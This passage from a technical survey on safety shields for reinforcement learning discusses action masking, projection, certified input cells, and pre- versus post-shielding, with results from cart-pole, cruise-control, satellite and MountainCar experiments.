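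Each additional input adds transitions from every cell. Meyer, Rungger and colleagues (2017), in *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers*, used SCOTS to keep a pole on a moving cart upright. Their input grid had 101 values between −5 and 5, and their state grid had 2.3 million cells. The abstraction had 3.1 billion transitions, about 13 for each pair of cell and input, and computing the safety controller took about an hour. Keeping only the inputs −5, 0 and 5 would cut the transitions by a factor of 34. This would more than offset halving all four cell widths, which multiplies the transitions by 16 when there is no disturbance, as in this model.

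A designer with limited memory therefore has to trade off the accuracy of the state grid against the number of available actions. With m input variables, halving the input spacing multiplies the number of transitions by about 2^m. The vehicle benchmark has 49 inputs, from seven values for each of two variables. Halving the spacing would give 13 values for each, or 169 inputs.

### Agents with continuous actions

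A neural network that controls a motor typically outputs real numbers such as 0.137, which almost never fall on the input grid. There are three ways to use a grid shield with such a network.

**Choosing from the certified list.** The agent can pick only from the finite list of inputs that the shield allows in the current cell. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) call this action masking in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For an agent that assigns a probability to each action, the mask sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and rescales the rest. For example, if the agent gives the inputs −0.5, 0 and 0.5 probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the shield forbids the input 0.5, the other two probabilities become 0.4 and 0.6. An agent that learns a value for each action takes the allowed action with the highest value, and considers only allowed actions when it estimates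 the value of the next state.

Recent work uses masks of this kind. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the learner a list of true-or-false values at every training step. The hypersonic-flight controller in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) learns using only discrete actions whose successors stay in a feasible set of abstract states. It selects from the allowed actions close to the previous one, or from the full allowed list if none are close.

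Masking replaces an agent's continuous actions with discrete ones. With ten values for each of four input variables, the agent has to rank 10,000 actions. Krasowski and colleagues also note that an agent cannot learn properly if the mask leaves only one or a few actions. The width-1 shield in the scalar example was this restrictive.

The agent can keep its continuous output while the shield executes the certified input nearest to each proposal. This resembles action projection, which the literature usually applies to continuous sets of safe actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), for example, the safeguard changes only unsafe actions and moves them to the boundary of the safe set. Even where all inputs are safe, a grid shield changes nearly every proposal, by up to half the input spacing.

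A proposal that lies between two certified inputs may still need to be changed. For the car in front of the pillar, steering hard left and steering hard right may both be safe while driving straight ahead is not. In the scalar example the change would be unnecessary, because the winning region is an interval, and if two inputs each keep a whole cell inside it, so does any input between them.

Projection also hides information from the agent. If all proposed actions from 0.1 upwards lead to the same executed action, they all earn the same reward, and the agent cannot learn from the reward that 0.1 was nearly allowed and 0.5 was not. A penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions would make the rewards differ, and Krasowski and colleagues list it as an option.

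**Certifying whole input cells.** The designer can divide the input range into cells of width μ and let the adversary pick the exact input within the chosen cell. The successor set for an input cell A then contains every cell that some state can reach under some input in A. The soundness proof from the first section applies unchanged, and the agent may use any real number in a certified input cell.

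Letting the adversary choose the input within a cell shrinks the winning region. With μ = 0.1 in the scalar example, the strongest input cell on the negative side is [−0.5, −0.4], and the adversary chooses −0.4, so the region ends where 1.5x − 0.4 = x, at 0.8. In general it ends at 1 − 2μ, however fine the state grid is. Adding the single inputs −0.5 and 0.5 to the list restores the region to 1. At x = 0.9, where every input up to −0.35 is safe, the shield then allows everything from −0.5 to −0.4. At x = 0.98 it allows only −0.5.

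Input cells also add transitions. The image of a state cell is now 1.5η + μ wide, so it touches 2.5 + μ/η cells on average instead of 2.5. With μ = 0.1, the average is 3 at η = 0.2 and 7.5 at η = 0.02. Each added transition is a real move under some input in the cell, but most are spurious for the input the agent applies. Refining only the state grid increases μ/η, so the input cells have to shrink with the state cells.

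Adding the input error to the disturbance bound w, as in the aircraft-landing problem, can be even looser, because the bound allows the error to vary during the period even though the agent holds its action constant.

When the certified inputs form a box, the shield can also rescale the agent's output to fit the box, so that every proposal becomes safe. Krasowski and colleagues propose this as the first form of masking for continuous actions. At x = 0.9, an output a between −0.5 and 0.5 would become −0.5 + 0.1(a + 0.5), so a proposal of 0 would become −0.45.

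Their version requires the safe box to have the same centre as the full range, but near the edge of the scalar example's winning region, no box centred on 0 is safe. The formula also works for off-centre boxes, but the same output then maps to a very different input in different cells. For the car at the pillar, a single box can cover only one of the two ways around it.

### Comparing the interventions

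Krasowski and colleagues tested masking, projection and replacement on an inverted pendulum and a two-dimensional quadrotor with five learning algorithms. Replacement executes either a random safe action or a fixed fallback whenever the agent proposes an unsafe action. All three methods kept the system safe. Replacement performed best on average, although it is the simplest, and penalizing the agent each time the safety check intervened improved training further.

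The interventions change how the agent explores. Projection sends all unsafe proposals to the boundary of the safe set, so the agent tries boundary actions far more often than others. Random replacement swaps each unsafe proposal for a safe action chosen uniformly at random, which encourages exploration but makes it harder for the agent to exploit what it has learned.

After an intervention, the learner can credit the result to the action it proposed, with or without a penalty, or to the action the shield executed. Krasowski and colleagues expect the executed action to suit algorithms that can learn from other policies' behaviour, and the proposed action to suit those that learn only from their own.

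Both benchmarks are small, and their safe actions came from set calculations on the exact state rather than a lookup table over grid cells. The ranking may not carry over to a grid shield, where projection changes almost every action and the set of allowed actions changes abruptly at cell edges.

### Shielding before or after training

In a 2023 study, Brorholt and colleagues compared two ways of using a grid shield. A pre-shield restricts the agent to safe actions during training, while a post-shield is added after training and corrects the agent's unsafe choices. They trained each agent ten times, evaluated each on 1,000 runs, and reported the averages. Pre-shielded agents outperformed post-shielded ones across the case studies.

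They give the most detailed figures for cruise control, where the cost is the accumulated distance to the car in front. When a post-shield intervenes, several safe actions may remain, so they also tested four rules for choosing among them. All four post-shields corrected the same agent, which had trained for 12,000 episodes with a penalty of 10 for each safety violation.

| Shield and rule | Cost | Corrections per run |
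|---|---|---|
| Post-shield, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Post-shield, trained to correct rarely | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Post-shield, trained to lower the cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Post-shield, safe action the agent rates highest | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Pre-shield | 6,912 | – |

The best rule lowers the cost by 5 per cent compared with a random choice, while the pre-shield lowers it by 39 per cent. Following the agent's own ratings does slightly worse than choosing at random. The study reports this change as −1.1 per cent, but its figures give an increase in cost. The ratings probably do badly because the agent rated each action as if it could go on driving without a shield. If it planned to follow more closely than the shield permits, its ratings are little help in choosing how to drive further back.

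The size of the gap depends on the training penalty. A penalty of 10 is tiny next to a distance cost in the thousands, so it gave the agent little incentive to learn to drive safely. Brorholt and colleagues also trained agents with penalties of 0, 100 and 1,000. Higher penalties made unshielded agents safer, but still not safe. The unshielded agents with the lowest cost were trained with low penalties and violated safety.

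In the bouncing-ball model, a policy can even have a low cost because it fails. Each hit adds 1 to the cost, and a run ends when the ball dies. Without a penalty for the ball's death, the lowest-cost policy is never to hit the ball. With a penalty of 1,000, the learned strategy made about 48 hits in two minutes and was still unsafe.

### How much the choice among safe actions matters

In the cruise-control table, the rule for choosing among safe actions changed the cost by less than 10 per cent, but Meyer and colleagues found cost differences of up to a factor of 50. Instead of training an agent, they solved a second game on the winning region of a permissive safety controller. The controller picks among the allowed inputs to keep a cost low, and the adversary picks successor cells to make it high. A discount factor λ between 0 and 1 sets how much future costs count. At λ = 0 the controller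 looks one step ahead, and at λ = 1 it minimises the long-run average cost.

For the cart and pole, one cost was the squared distance from the upright, centred position. In simulation the average cost was 1.610 at λ = 0, 1.113 at λ = 1/2, 0.023 at λ = 15/16 and 1.246 at λ = 1. All these controllers come from the same permissive shield and are equally safe.

The controller for λ = 1 has the best guarantee on the abstraction but performs poorly on the simulated system. Meyer and colleagues blame spurious chains of transitions, since longer chains can stray further from reality. A controller that plans for the worst case over an unlimited horizon prepares for sequences that never happen. The guaranteed bound was 5.117, more than 200 times the best cost they measured. For a heating and cooling system, they tried to reproduce the adversary's worst sequence by choosing the disturbance at each step,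 but usually could not.

A learning agent avoids this problem because it trains on trajectories of the real or simulated system. Spurious transitions reduce its reward only by causing the shield to remove actions.

### Returns under a conservative and a permissive shield

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* tests how much agents gain when a shield removes fewer actions. For each of the three systems described in the section on grid designs, it compares agents trained without a shield, with the shield from the original grid, and with the shield from the transformed grid. The agents learn in either the original or the transformed coordinates. The satellite's return counts the destinations it reaches, so higher is better. Lower is better for the ball, which is scored on hits, and the cart-pole, which is scored on penalties for leaving the track.

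| System and learning coordinates | No shield | Original-grid shield | Transformed-grid shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, original | 1.123 | 0.786 | 1.499 |
| Satellite, transformed | 0.917 | 0.889 | 1.176 |
| Bouncing ball, original | 39.897 | 37.607 | 36.593 |
| Bouncing ball, transformed | 39.128 | 40.024 | 39.099 |
| Cart-pole, original | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| Cart-pole, transformed | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

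The effect on return is clearest for the satellite. When it learns in the original coordinates, the original-grid shield lowers the return by 30 per cent and the transformed one raises it by 33 per cent. A destination appears at a random place within the outer circle and moves only when the satellite reaches it. If one appears deep inside the zone that the original-grid shield forbids around the central obstacle, the satellite can never reach it and earns nothing more in that run. The team did not test this explanation for the lower return, but it follows from their rules.

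For the ball, the choice of learning coordinates matters about as much as the shield. Under the transformed-grid shield, an agent needs 36.6 hits if it learns in the original coordinates and 39.1 if it learns in energy and velocity, a difference of 2.5 hits. The difference between no shield and the best shield is 3.3 hits.

The cart-pole numbers are too small to rank the shields. The values look like averages over the 1,000 test runs. If so, the first row corresponds to 7, 19 and 1 penalties. The penalty applies only when the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from its start, so these figures do not measure how often an unshielded agent drops the pole.

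The team concludes that the transformed shield gives the best result for every model, whichever coordinates the agent learns in. This holds, though the cart-pole result in the last row is a tie and the margin for the ball in transformed coordinates is 0.03 hits. They also conclude that learning works better in the original coordinates, but this is true in only four of the nine comparisons.

### Why a shield can raise the return

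Every policy available to a shielded agent is also available to an unshielded one, so the best possible return without a shield is at least as high as the best with one. Likewise, if one shield allows every action that another allows, the best possible return under the first is at least as high as under the second. Splitting every cell of a grid, with exact successors and the same period, therefore cannot lower the best possible return.

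The satellite's gain from 1.123 to 1.499 must therefore come from the learning process or from chance. The unshielded agent could have flown the same routes but did not find them during training. A shield helps by removing bad options before the agent tries them, and Brorholt and colleagues also saw faster convergence with a pre-shield in the ball experiment. With more training, the unshielded agent should catch up, at least if only the return counts.

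A measured difference thus combines the loss from forbidden good actions with the gain from easier learning, and results from a single training budget cannot separate the two. A short budget favours any shield, even a conservative one. To isolate the return lost to a coarse grid, an experiment would have to vary the cell width, keep the learner fixed, and train until the return levels off. Neither study by the Aalborg team does this. The 2024 study varies the grid's coordinates, but neither shield in a pair allows every action the other allows, so either could have the higher best possible return.

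The other difficulty is that training the same agent twice can, by chance, give different policies. The 2024 study reports one number per setting without a spread. Testing a finished agent on 1,000 runs measures that agent precisely but does not show how another training run would turn out.

### MountainCar and the limit to finite actions

In a more recent experiment, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) build a shield for a system with unknown dynamics (*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*). They use recorded transitions to estimate a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, then subtract a margin proportional to the grid spacing from each estimate. The state grid has 200 positions and 30 velocities. They repeat the training with 30 random seeds.

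Their test is a version of MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. The car can push left, push right or coast. It must keep its position between −1.5 and 0.6 and its speed within 0.07 per step, and the goal starts at position 0.5. They used two learners, DQN and SARSA. DQN uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, while SARSA is a simpler method that evaluates the policy it is following.

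| Learner | Shield | Runs without any unsafe step | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | off | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN | on | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA | off | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA | on | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the safety result, but it could explain the changes in how often the learners reach the goal. If the shield made no difference, a gap at least as large as DQN's would appear in about one comparison in seven, and one as large as SARSA's in more than half (by Fisher's exact test). Even with 30 seeds, it is therefore unclear whether the shield helps one learner and hurts the other. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and read their return curves as evidence only that shielding does not greatly harm learning.

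They explain SARSA's lower rate by the need to build up momentum, which the shield restricts near the edge of the safe set. The goal's position may also contribute. By the car's equations, a car that passes the goal, at 0.5, faster than about 0.013 per step cannot brake before 0.6. A shield that has to keep the car safe indefinitely should therefore rule out faster arrivals, even though the run ends at the goal. The remaining arrival speeds, from 0 to 0.013, span only about three points on their velocity grid. Treating the goal as a safe end point would remove this restriction without refining the grid.

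Their three actions include both extreme thrusts, so this shield should lose few states because of the input grid. But the method works only for finite action sets, because it compares all actions to find the safest and lists those that pass. To extend it to large or continuous sets, Hashimoto and colleagues suggest either replacing the comparison with an optimisation over the whole set or selecting a few candidate actions for each state, for example from a set of points that covers the range. If a learner is then to use actions between the candidates, the method also needs a margin for them, as with the input cells above.
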